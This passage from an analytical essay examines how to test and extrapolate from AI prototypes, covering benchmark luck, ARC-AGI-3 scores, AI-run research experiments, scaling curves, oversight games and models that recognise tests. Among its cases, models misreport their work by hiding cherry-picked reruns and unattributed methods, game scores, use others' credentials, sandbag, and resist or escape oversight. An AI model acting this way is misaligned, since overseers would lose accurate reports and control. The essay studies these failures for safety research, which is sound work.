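or 6.5 percentage points. If 80 agents of exactly this ability each take such a test, the highest score will on average be about 2.4 standard errors above the truth. The winner would appear to solve about 66% of tasks, 16 points too many, although it is no better than the others. With 1,000 agents the excess would be about 21 points.

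This calculation assumes that each agent's luck is independent. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, all the agents face the same tasks, which reduces the problem. If every agent always solved 20 of the 60 tasks, never solved another 20, and had an even chance on the rest, luck would affect only the last 20. The highest score among 80 agents would then overstate that agent's ability by about 9 points. The agents also differ in real ability, so the highest score partly reflects skill.

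Testing the best candidates on more tasks reduces the effect of luck on their scores. The Darwin Gödel Machine does this on SWE-bench by increasing the number of tasks from 60 to 200, but the 200 include the original 60, so some of the luck remains. An agent with a true success rate of 50% that scored 66% on the first 60 tasks by luck and 50% on the other 140 would score about 55% overall. Reporting results on only the 140 new tasks would remove the bias.

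The Polyglot results show the size of the effect in practice. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search and 30.7% on the full benchmark. The first agent scored 14.0% and 14.2% respectively, so the 50 tasks do not seem to have been easier in general. The measured improvement fell by about a third, from 24 points to 16.5.

The 16.5-point gain may slightly overstate the improvement, because the full Polyglot benchmark of 225 exercises includes the 50 used in the search. If the agent solved the same 19 of those 50 in both tests, it solved about 50 of the other 175, or 29%. That is still twice the first agent's rate, so the improvement is real. The drop from 38% on the 50 search tasks to about 31% on the full benchmark equals fewer than four tasks out of 50, about one standard error. It could come from lucky selection, changes that suited those tasks, or both.

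Zhang and colleagues also ran the search using only Polyglot's Python tasks, then tested the best agent on the other programming languages. It did about as well as an agent evolved on all the languages, and much better than the first agent. This result is more convincing than any score from the search itself because luck on the Python tasks could not have produced it.

LeWorldModel's two-task lead over DINO-WM is small enough that tuning could matter, since researchers usually tune their own method more than its rivals. V-JEPA 2-AC's results depend partly on a camera position chosen after several tries. The Tiger result is less open to such bias, because the agent's score matched a value that Veness and colleagues could not adjust.

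### Tests of general ability

The tests so far use tasks that suit each design, so results from a program that plays Tiger can't be compared with results from one that controls a robot arm. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026 by the ARC Prize Foundation, is meant to measure the general ability to learn something new. Its small turn-based games come with no instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan a way to win. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people without preparation solved all 135 games.

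The score depends on how efficiently a system wins. If a person needs $h$ actions to finish a level and the system needs $a$, the system scores

$$\min\!\Big(1,\ \big(h/a\big)^2\Big)$$

on that level, and later levels count for more. A system that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. The person in the formula is the second-best of ten first-time players. Only actions in the game count, so a system can reason for as long as it likes before each move. A score of 100% therefore means that the system matched a good beginner's efficiency on every level.

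| 2026 | Model | Standard software | Adapter that keeps the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The best score rose from under 1% to 100% in nine months. Faisal, the source of the December figures, also reports that ARC Prize is planning a successor, ARC-AGI-4, for early 2027. It will include tasks that require new ideas rather than applying known ones.

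Much of the difference between the last two columns comes from memory. The standard software lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* attributes GPT-5.6 Sol's low official score to software that discarded its reasoning after every action. OpenAI, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), reports that its own software let the model finish all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. OpenAI calls the overall gain a tripling, but 38.3% is almost five times 7.8%, so those two scores may cover different sets of games.

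ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists a cost of about $26,000 for the 62.7% run and $19,000 for the 99.9% run, so extra computing does not explain the gain. The adapter contains nothing specific to the games. François Chollet, who devised the tests, accepts general settings of this kind but rules out software written for the benchmark. Results with such software support his rule. With a hand-written harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the harness was made for and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

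The leading systems are language models with a memory, and none of them implements any of the seven designs. Their success is still relevant to LeCun's design, which has a separate module for predicting the world, and to Hyperon, which has a separate store for explicit statements. ARC Prize observed that GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar games into short symbolic world models. It wrote the rules as logical statements and invented a shorthand to track the state of the game and plan its moves. Astra therefore did something similar to what both parts do, without having either. Researchers could test whether Astra plays well because of these notes by corrupting them partway through a game and seeing whether its play gets worse.

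It is less clear how far a high score reflects general ability. The format of the ARC-AGI-3 games is public, so developers could train models on similar puzzles without seeing the real ones. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a check on this using Witness, Guanghan Ning's private set of interactive puzzles. Opus 5 had a large lead over earlier models on ARC-AGI-3, but on Witness it only tied with Kimi K3 and Fable 5. It worked out a game with common mechanics before making its first move, but did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on puzzles of the same genre. One private benchmark can't settle the question, and newer models now lead ARC-AGI-3.

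The same difficulty would arise in testing a prototype of OaK or Hyperon. If its designers had studied the benchmark, a high score could reflect what they knew about such games, and a low score would be hard to attribute to the design. A fair test would use a benchmark that appeared after the prototype was finished.

### AI systems that build prototypes

People still supply the search procedure and the score in the Darwin Gödel Machine. AI systems may soon be able to do the whole job, including choosing what to try. Two experiments published in October 2026 measured how close they are, and the main results seem to conflict.

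*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a better way to train a language model after pretraining. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on graphics processors. Epoch AI compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent method developed by humans in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on that method, and neither had internet access.

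Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but only 15% at equal running time because it made training much slower. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. The longer report by Owen (2026) lists its share of the human method's gain as 2%.

Fable 5 and Sol both made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best. Their reasoning shows that they knew this would inflate the scores, and Fable 5 described the purpose as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out. Both also presented methods as new when their reasoning showed that the methods came from existing work.

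GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, whose training data probably included the paper, also fell short of the human result. Astra got the highest score among the models by partly rebuilding the published method without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild the method but stopped after several failed experiments. Fable 5 also fell short when the researchers gave it the paper. The models therefore seem to have difficulty carrying out an idea as well as coming up with one.

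TasteVal's results are much more favourable. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts with relevant research experience and took the best human attempt on each of eight tasks as the baseline. Opus 5.5 reached comparable scores with less than half the computing, a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). A run by Opus 5.5 cost about $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The comparison probably disadvantages the model, because each baseline is the best of about three human attempts, while the model's figure averages six runs per task. Its lead over a typical expert may therefore be larger than 2.3.

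TasteVal supplies the problem, the Coder and a quick, reliable score, and a model can do well by refining known methods. Jaffe and Sherburn had a language model classify 540 of the submissions by how new they were. It found none with a component absent from the existing literature, and the experts' submissions contained none either. Epoch AI, by contrast, asked models for an invention that beat a strong existing method and left them to do all the programming and reporting.

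Jaffe and Sherburn also tested how much the supplied score matters. On four tasks they withheld the scoring method and the validation data, so the model had to devise its own measure of progress. The multiplier fell by more than half for both models, from 1.12 to 0.54 for Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for the older Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5's own tests often predicted the real score poorly. Four tasks are too few for either drop to be statistically significant, and the experts had never faced the harder version, so the low figures may be unfair to the models.

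A third experiment used human graders instead of an automatic score. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, researchers gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, and the people who had written the papers graded the results as conference reviewers. They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that the agents managed the reading, the computing and hundreds of experiments, but struggled to recognize when an approach had failed. The agents' own automated reviewers identified many of the faults that the human graders later found, but the agents largely failed to fix them. Two papers are a small sample, and the graders had already answered the same questions themselves, which may have made them stricter.

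TasteVal does not test the separate skill of picking a worthwhile question. Anthropic measured part of that skill by showing models 92 pairs of research proposals on AI safety and asking which proposal in each pair experienced researchers preferred. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% agreement between people.

On this evidence, an AI system could already help considerably with prototypes that have a reliable score, for example by developing faster context trees for the AIXI agent or better planners for LeWorldModel. It would be less useful for OmegaClaw or the Explainer in Scientist AI until someone defines a good score for them.

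Users of such a system also need to guard against its statistical mistakes. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human researchers first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, so it could easily mistake luck for progress. TasteVal limits the effect of such mistakes by hiding the final test score from the Researcher until the end. Epoch AI's researchers had to find the inflated results by checking the work themselves.

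AI checks can also miss cheating. Jaffe and Sherburn used an auditor built on Opus 5.5 to look for submissions that broke the rules, and people reviewed only the ones it flagged. It flagged none of the official submissions from the current leading models, including Opus 5.5. Any trick the auditor missed would have stayed in the results, and an auditor may be especially likely to miss tricks by a copy of the same model.

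## Extrapolating from prototypes to much more capable systems

All the tests so far measure existing systems, but the seven designs are plans for systems far more capable than their prototypes. Using a prototype to predict how the finished design would behave is therefore extrapolation.

Shipbuilders successfully extrapolate from scale models to full-size ships. A model at 1/25 of a ship's length, towed at 1/5 of its speed, makes the same pattern of waves, so engineers can scale up its wave resistance. Friction between hull and water scales differently, so they calculate it separately. They know which measurements carry over to the full-size ship, but nobody has a comparable theory for AI.

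### Missing properties and parts tested separately

Replacing part of a proposed architecture can remove the property that researchers want to study. For example, a person chooses every goal in the prototypes of LeCun's agent, so even a version a thousand times larger would not test the fixed drives in his design.

More computing power doesn't always bring a prototype closer to its design either. A short program can print the digits of π, so AIXI would soon learn to predict them. The agent built by Veness and colleagues uses context trees, which look for patterns in recent history. As far as anyone knows, the digits of π contain no such patterns, so the agent would probably guess each new digit no better than chance, however deep its trees.

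Parts that work well alone can also fail together. Suppose a world model rates 99% of plans correctly and rates the other 1% as far better than they are. It will look nearly perfect when tested on random plans. But a planner that compares 10 random plans and picks the highest rated has a 9.6% chance of choosing an overrated one, and a planner that compares 100 has a 63% chance. The stronger planner makes the whole system worse, even though it would do better than the weaker one if both were tested with a perfect simulator.

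### Two curves through the same measurements

Even if nothing is missing, several curves may fit the same results. Suppose that a researcher measures a system's error rate after training it with $N = 10^6$ and $N = 10^8$ units of computing. The error might follow a power law, or part of it might never go away:

$$e_1(N) = 2N^{-0.1} \qquad\qquad e_2(N) = 0.15 + b\,N^{-c}$$

With $b \approx 3.31$ and $c \approx 0.162$, both curves pass through both measurements.

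| $N$ | Power law | Curve with a floor of 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ (measured) | 0.502 | 0.502 |
| 10⁷ | 0.399 | 0.393 |
| 10⁸ (measured) | 0.317 | 0.317 |
| 10¹⁰ | 0.200 | 0.229 |
| 10¹² | 0.126 | 0.187 |

The curves differ by less than 0.01 at 10⁷, so telling them apart there would take about 23,000 test questions, even if the other two measurements were exact. At 10¹⁰, about 800 questions would be enough, so one measurement further out is more useful than a very precise one in the middle.

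The choice of curve can matter a great deal. If the system becomes useful or dangerous once its error falls below 0.15, the power law predicts that this will happen at about 1.8 × 10¹¹ units, while the other curve predicts that it will never happen.

### Trends that held and abilities that arrived suddenly

Some trends have held across very large increases in scale. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's error in predicting text falls as a power law as the model, its training data or the computing used to train it grows, with some trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had predicted GPT-4's final error from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing.

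Conclusions drawn from such a trend can still be wrong. Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of any extra computing on larger models. In 2022 DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size of its earlier Gopher, on more than four times as much text. Chinchilla used about the same amount of computing as Gopher and performed better.

Researchers also can't predict from a smooth fall in prediction error when a particular ability will appear. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, argues that large changes in scale bring changes in kind. A small amount of uranium won't sustain a nuclear chain reaction, but enough of it packed tightly together will. In AI, he cites translation by models of the GPT-3 family, whose BLEU score rose from 5 to 25 as they grew from 100 million to 400 million parameters. He also cites *grokking*, in which a small network learned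 its training examples perfectly within about 1,000 steps but failed on new ones. It began to generalize after about 100,000 steps and was nearly perfect on new examples by a million.

Steinhardt argues that anyone who trusts trends should expect more surprises in AI, including failures that no current system shows. He counts four major breaks in the field, around 1995, 2015, 2020 and 2021, and sees a trend of such breaks becoming more frequent. He concedes that he may have picked examples that fit and noticed recent ones more easily, and four cases is a small sample. He also thinks experimental findings often generalize surprisingly far. He recommends reasoning about possible failures in advance as well as running experiments.

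The main objection is that many jumps come from how researchers score performance. Suppose a task takes ten steps and a single mistake ruins the result. If the model's chance of getting each step right is independent of the other steps, its success rate is its accuracy per step raised to the tenth power.

| Accuracy on each step | 50% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success on the whole task | 0.1% | 2.8% | 10.7% | 34.9% | 59.9% | 90.4% |

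Someone who saw only the second row would think the ability appeared almost from nowhere. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford argued in 2023 that this effect explains most reported jumps in language models' abilities. When they gave GPT-3 models partial credit for nearly correct sums, arithmetic scores improved smoothly with model size. The BLEU metric may have had a similar effect on translation results, because it rewards runs of up to four matching words. ARC-AGI-3's scoring formula squares a system's efficiency, which probably exaggerated part of this year's rise from under 1% to 100%.

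This objection weakens the evidence for sudden jumps, but it doesn't make the outcomes predictable. A break-in that needs ten correct steps either works or doesn't, so only the second row matters to the victim. A smooth measure also helps only if someone finds it before the jump. Neel Nanda and colleagues later analyzed a network that had grokked a type of arithmetic and found that the general method had been forming gradually before the test scores rose, but by then they knew what to look for. For a prototype, it therefore helps to record the accuracy of each step as well as the final result.

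### Does oversight keep up?

The same questions arise for methods of supervising strong systems with weaker ones. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* measures how a supervisor's chance of success changes with the capability gap. The researchers had many language models play four games against each other. In each game a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" that wants to evade oversight:

- In *Mafia*, five villagers try to identify a secret killer among them.
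- In *Debate*, the Guard judges an argument between two Houdinis.
- In *Backdoor Code*, Houdini hides a malicious function in a program and the Guard inspects it.
- In *Wargames*, an AI at a fictional company tries to escape over five simulated months, and a third model narrates what happens.

They gave each model an Elo score for each role, as in chess. A gap of 400 points means the weaker player should win one game in eleven. They then compared these scores with the models' general ability, as measured by ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers.

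The researchers expected skill to follow a three-part line that is flat while a model is too weak to play properly, rises with general ability, then flattens once the model plays as well as anyone can. They tested this on a simple game in which players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who always leaves the count at 1, 6, 11 or 16 cannot lose, so more general ability does not help a model that has found this rule.

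More capable judges did better in Debate, but more capable debaters did not. This suggests that supervision by debate could keep working as both sides improve. In the researchers' model, however, the debaters' performance could be flat either because they have reached the upper limit of what persuasion can achieve or because they are still too weak for extra ability to help them deceive. In the second case, their performance would start to improve at some higher level of ability. The researchers consider flat performance natural in a contest between two debaters, but the data cannot rule out the second explanation. That explanation could also apply to Wargames, where the escaping AI's performance was nearly flat too.

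The researchers also studied *nested* oversight, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next. Suppose that the final system is 800 points stronger than the first supervisor, that skill in both roles rises point for point with general ability, and that the game favours the Guard by 400 points when the players are equal. The Guard then has a 9% chance of success in a single step. With four steps of 200 points, it has a 76% chance at each step but must succeed at all four, so its overall chance is about 33% (0.76⁴), and splitting the gap into five steps doesn't improve this.

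For a total gap of 400 points, the researchers estimated the best chance of success as 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. For comparison, they note that US rules require less than one fatal aircraft accident per 100,000 hours of flight. The estimates depend on toy games, on a popularity rating used as a measure of intelligence, and on linear fits that may not hold outside the measured range. They are useful mainly because they turn "oversight will scale" into a numerical claim that tests on later models can contradict.

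### Models that recognize a test

A weak system's behaviour in tests is a reasonable guide to its behaviour in real use because it can't distinguish one from the other. A much more capable system may detect the difference and behave differently, so the same test can become less informative as systems improve. This makes it risky to extrapolate from weak prototypes to strong successors.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reported signs of this in December 2026. It calls a system *monitorable* to the extent that monitors can catch it misbehaving, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) finds that several properties that make this possible are weakening. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026).

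The 96% figure does not show that the model behaved differently as a result. Interpreting it also requires knowing how often the model had the same suspicion in ordinary use. If the rate were 95% on real tasks, the suspicion would barely help the model distinguish them from tests. If it were only 2%, the model could behave one way in nearly every test and another way in nearly all real work.

Anthropic has tried to measure how recognising a test affects behaviour by examining activity inside the model. A judge found that this recognition had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) cites these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, but objects that Anthropic doesn't report whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much.

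Models may not always behave better when they think they are being tested. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models that often reasoned about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, perhaps because they took the test's obstacles for a puzzle to solve. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests remained useful for ranking models. But extrapolating how often a future system will ignore a warning requires the actual rate, which a ranking doesn't provide.

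A model might also deliberately score badly. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes two possible motives from Anthropic's 2026 risk report. The model might be reluctant to behave dishonestly, or a low score could improve its chances of release or reduce the monitoring it faces. If this happened in a test of dangerous abilities, the results could flatten out like the curve with a floor, even though the ability was still growing.

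### Testing agents in closed simulations

In *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*, Jake Cannell proposes testing agents in simulated worlds where they have no way of knowing about the test. Small societies of agents grow up, learn, cooperate and compete while human judges watch and can inspect their thoughts. Information flows only out of the simulation, so the agents never learn their scores and cannot learn to please the judges. They may not even have the concept of a simulation.

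The final test in his proposal puts an agent in the situation that people fear most, in which it has defeated all its rivals and gained power over its world. It must then choose between giving up its own life to bring everyone else back and keeping its power forever. The experimenters could also copy the losers out of several simulations and have them vote on which winner's world they would prefer to live in. Developers would repeat such tests as they scaled up the agents and keep the most altruistic designs.

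Cannell argues for testing AGI in simulation by analogy with ordinary engineering practice. Carmakers crash cars in simulations before they build them, and governments simulate nuclear weapons instead of exploding them. An AGI could be more dangerous than either, so testing it first in the real world would be reckless. The proposal also addresses the hardest part of the problem directly, because the agent gets what looks to it like a real opportunity to seize control.

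This method rules out pretrained language models, however, because they have read about AI tests and simulations. The agents would have to learn everything inside the simulated world, so the method might suit Sutton's OaK but not Hyperon or any other design that relies on a language model. Cannell expects an early AGI to need 100 to 1,000 high-end graphics processors. A cluster of 1,000 could run hundreds of agents at once only if the agents shared most of their memories and skills, which would make them less varied than a real society.

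The comparison with weapons is also weaker than it looks, because physicists calibrated their simulations against decades of real explosions, whereas nobody has observed an AGI gaining power over the real world. An agent that behaved generously in a simulated kingdom would also learn new facts on release, including that people had been evaluating it throughout its life.

### How much can people learn before the first critical try?

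The deepest disagreement about extrapolation concerns systems that could do irreversible harm. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues in *AGI Ruin* that failing on the first really dangerous try would be fatal and leave no second try. He concludes that a system tested only in conditions where failure is survivable has to work in conditions where failure is not.

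Yudkowsky expects that some failures would not appear in any number of small, safe experiments. A system that would resist correction gains nothing by resisting while people can easily stop it, so it may first resist when nobody can correct it. Similarly, someone can watch a company's treasurer for years, see nothing wrong, and still learn little about what the treasurer would do with sole control of the accounts. Yudkowsky does not think that safety is impossible in principle, but he thinks the field is not on course to solve the problem in time.

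Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, argued in 2016 that people might build AGI by known methods, without any new insight into intelligence. He called this "prosaic" AGI and said that researchers could start working on its safety immediately because they already knew roughly what it would be. He considered the architecture the most important unknown detail, but didn't think this was a good reason to wait. If researchers bet on the most likely architecture and it has a 40% chance of being the right one, knowing the answer in advance could make their work at most 1/0.4 = 2.5 times as productive. The success of language models since then supports his premise, though a different kind of system could still replace the leading models.

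Known methods don't make the problem easy. Christiano gives the example of an automated company that uses reinforcement learning to maximize profit. It might produce better goods, but it might also learn to influence governments or extort rivals. Nobody knows how to write a reward that captures what people want.

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano accepts that people have to get the first critical try right but denies that this makes earlier experiments uninformative. He says Yudkowsky often conflates the two claims. Several prototypes support Christiano. The Darwin Gödel Machine removed the markers that exposed its errors, and the critic in the debate experiment learned to attack correct solutions. Both are small, harmless examples of a system exploiting its score, which theorists had feared in much stronger systems. OpenAI now gives AI auditors a lot of compute to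 search for rarer failures, and the auditors have caught models using other people's credentials and fabricating replacement records without telling the user.

Yudkowsky could reply that these failures show up early because the models had no incentive to hide them or were unable to. Fixing every visible failure might then leave only the hidden ones. Neither side can settle this with experiments on current systems alone. It would help if researchers predicted a failure from small systems and then found it, in the predicted form, in a much stronger one. A badly wrong prediction would support Yudkowsky's position.

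Part of the dispute is about speed. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* says the main difference is over how hard it would be to stop at a system that can do research by itself but is not yet much more competent than people. If developers can stop there, they can use the system to help with safety before going further. If progress would accelerate out of control soon after that point, they may have little time to use what they learn.

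### Is there a threshold for self-improvement?

In a simple model of how runaway improvement could begin, each improvement to an AI system makes possible $r$ further improvements of the same size. After three rounds, the total is 2.9 improvements if $r = 0.95$ and 3.2 if $r = 1.05$, a difference that noise could easily hide. After 100 rounds, the totals are about 20, which is the limit for $r = 0.95$, and 2,600, which would keep growing without limit. A short experiment, such as the 80 iterations of the Darwin Gödel Machine, may therefore not show whether a system's $r$ is above or below the threshold of 1.

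John von Neumann described a threshold of this kind in the 1940s. Below some critical complexity, a machine can only build machines simpler than itself, but above it a machine could build successors at least as complex as itself. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, propose an equivalent for AI. They argue that lasting self-improvement requires *introspection*, which they define as the ability to simulate one's own operations and possible changes to them. They use a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene to prove that a program can contain and run a full description of itself, and they show that such a program can be equivalent to a Gödel machine.

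They judge that current language models fall short because they have only partial access to their own workings and can't fully change them. They note that many self-improvement loops level off quickly, sometimes after a few rounds, and that the successful ones depend on outside benchmarks. This fits the evidence from the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose language model was frozen.

The theory has no measure of how much introspection a system has, so nobody can measure how close a model is to complete self-description. The theorem shows that complete self-description is possible, but the claim that it is necessary depends on the theory's formal definition of self-improvement. AI could also speed up its own development without it, since a research team of people and models can train a better model even if no member has a full description of itself.

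Companies use another kind of threshold, which triggers extra precautions. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-6.2 Astra is its first publicly released model to reach its "High" level for AI self-improvement. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed a comparable threshold. thezvi disputes this in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, citing the evaluator METR's estimate that AI was making research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times faster, and possibly up to 3 times faster. The estimate is for a somewhat different internal model, so it doesn't settle the dispute.

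A speed-up of 1.9 is large, but it is not enough to determine whether $r$ is above 1, because research could run twice as fast while each new gain became more than twice as hard to find. To estimate $r$, a researcher would have to measure how much the speed-up grows from one model to the next, and how much of that growth comes from the AI's own work rather than extra computing.

### Dreyfus and the first step

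The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who criticized AI research from the 1960s onwards, thought the field kept making the same mistake. Researchers would treat an early success as the first step on a continuous path to human-like intelligence, and count every later improvement as progress along that path. He called this the first-step fallacy, a term he took from the machine translation pioneer Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. Dreyfus's brother Stuart compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon, when climbing trees can bring a monkey slightly closer but never get it there.

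Some programs of the early 1970s could follow instructions about a few toy blocks, and their makers hoped to extend this to everyday life by adding more facts. The work stalled because ordinary situations require background knowledge that nobody could list in full. Dreyfus objected mainly to programs that follow explicit rules, and networks that learn from data have since done many things he thought those programs could not do.

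Language models also show that an early system can be a step toward a much more capable one. Developers kept enlarging and refining one basic recipe, and the models went from writing short passages of plausible text to proving famous conjectures. An improvement to a prototype is therefore progress toward the full design if it removes one of the obstacles between them. LeWorldModel could score 100% on its short block-pushing task without getting any closer to planning a trip to Paris. H-JEPA's gain in the maze is better evidence of progress, because planning over longer distances is one of the obstacles to LeCun's design.

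### Making extrapolation safer

Researchers can write down a prediction before they run the larger experiment. A straight line through H-JEPA's maze results for one, two and three levels would have put four levels at about 98%, but the actual result was 63%. A researcher who had predicted 98% would have learned that their idea of why levels help was incomplete. Without a written prediction, researchers can easily explain either result afterwards.

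AISI has done something similar for oversight. In May 2026 it published *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a forecast that drew on 25 expert interviews. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, checked it against tests of new models seven months later. Many of the properties that monitoring depends on were weakening, as the forecast had warned, and some were weakening faster than AISI had anticipated. Because AISI made its forecast before the tests, it can see that it underestimated how fast some properties would weaken and correct its next forecast accordingly.

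Tests at several scales make such predictions possible. Detecting a bend in the curve takes at least three sizes, spaced far enough apart, as the two curves above show. A good procedure is to build four or five versions, fit the trend on all but the largest, and predict the largest one's performance before testing it. Enlarging the components separately as well as together also helps, because it would expose the planner whose results get worse as it becomes stronger, which a test of the complete system at one size would miss.

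Finally, reports on a prototype should state the limits within which its results hold. For V-JEPA 2-AC, these might be the tested type of robot arm, movements of up to 13 centimetres and a manually chosen camera position. For a debate method, they might be judges no more than a certain number of Elo points below the debaters, on questions where the judge can check quotations. Anyone who used the results outside those limits would then know they were making a new assumption.

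OpenAI warns that a test environment that looked realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to identify as artificial, and that evidence that justified confidence in one generation may not be enough for its successor. Researchers could therefore state the conditions under which a behavioural result stops applying. For example, a result might hold only while a model suspects it is being tested about as often in real use as in the test itself. A new model that failed this check would have to be retested in a more realistic environment.
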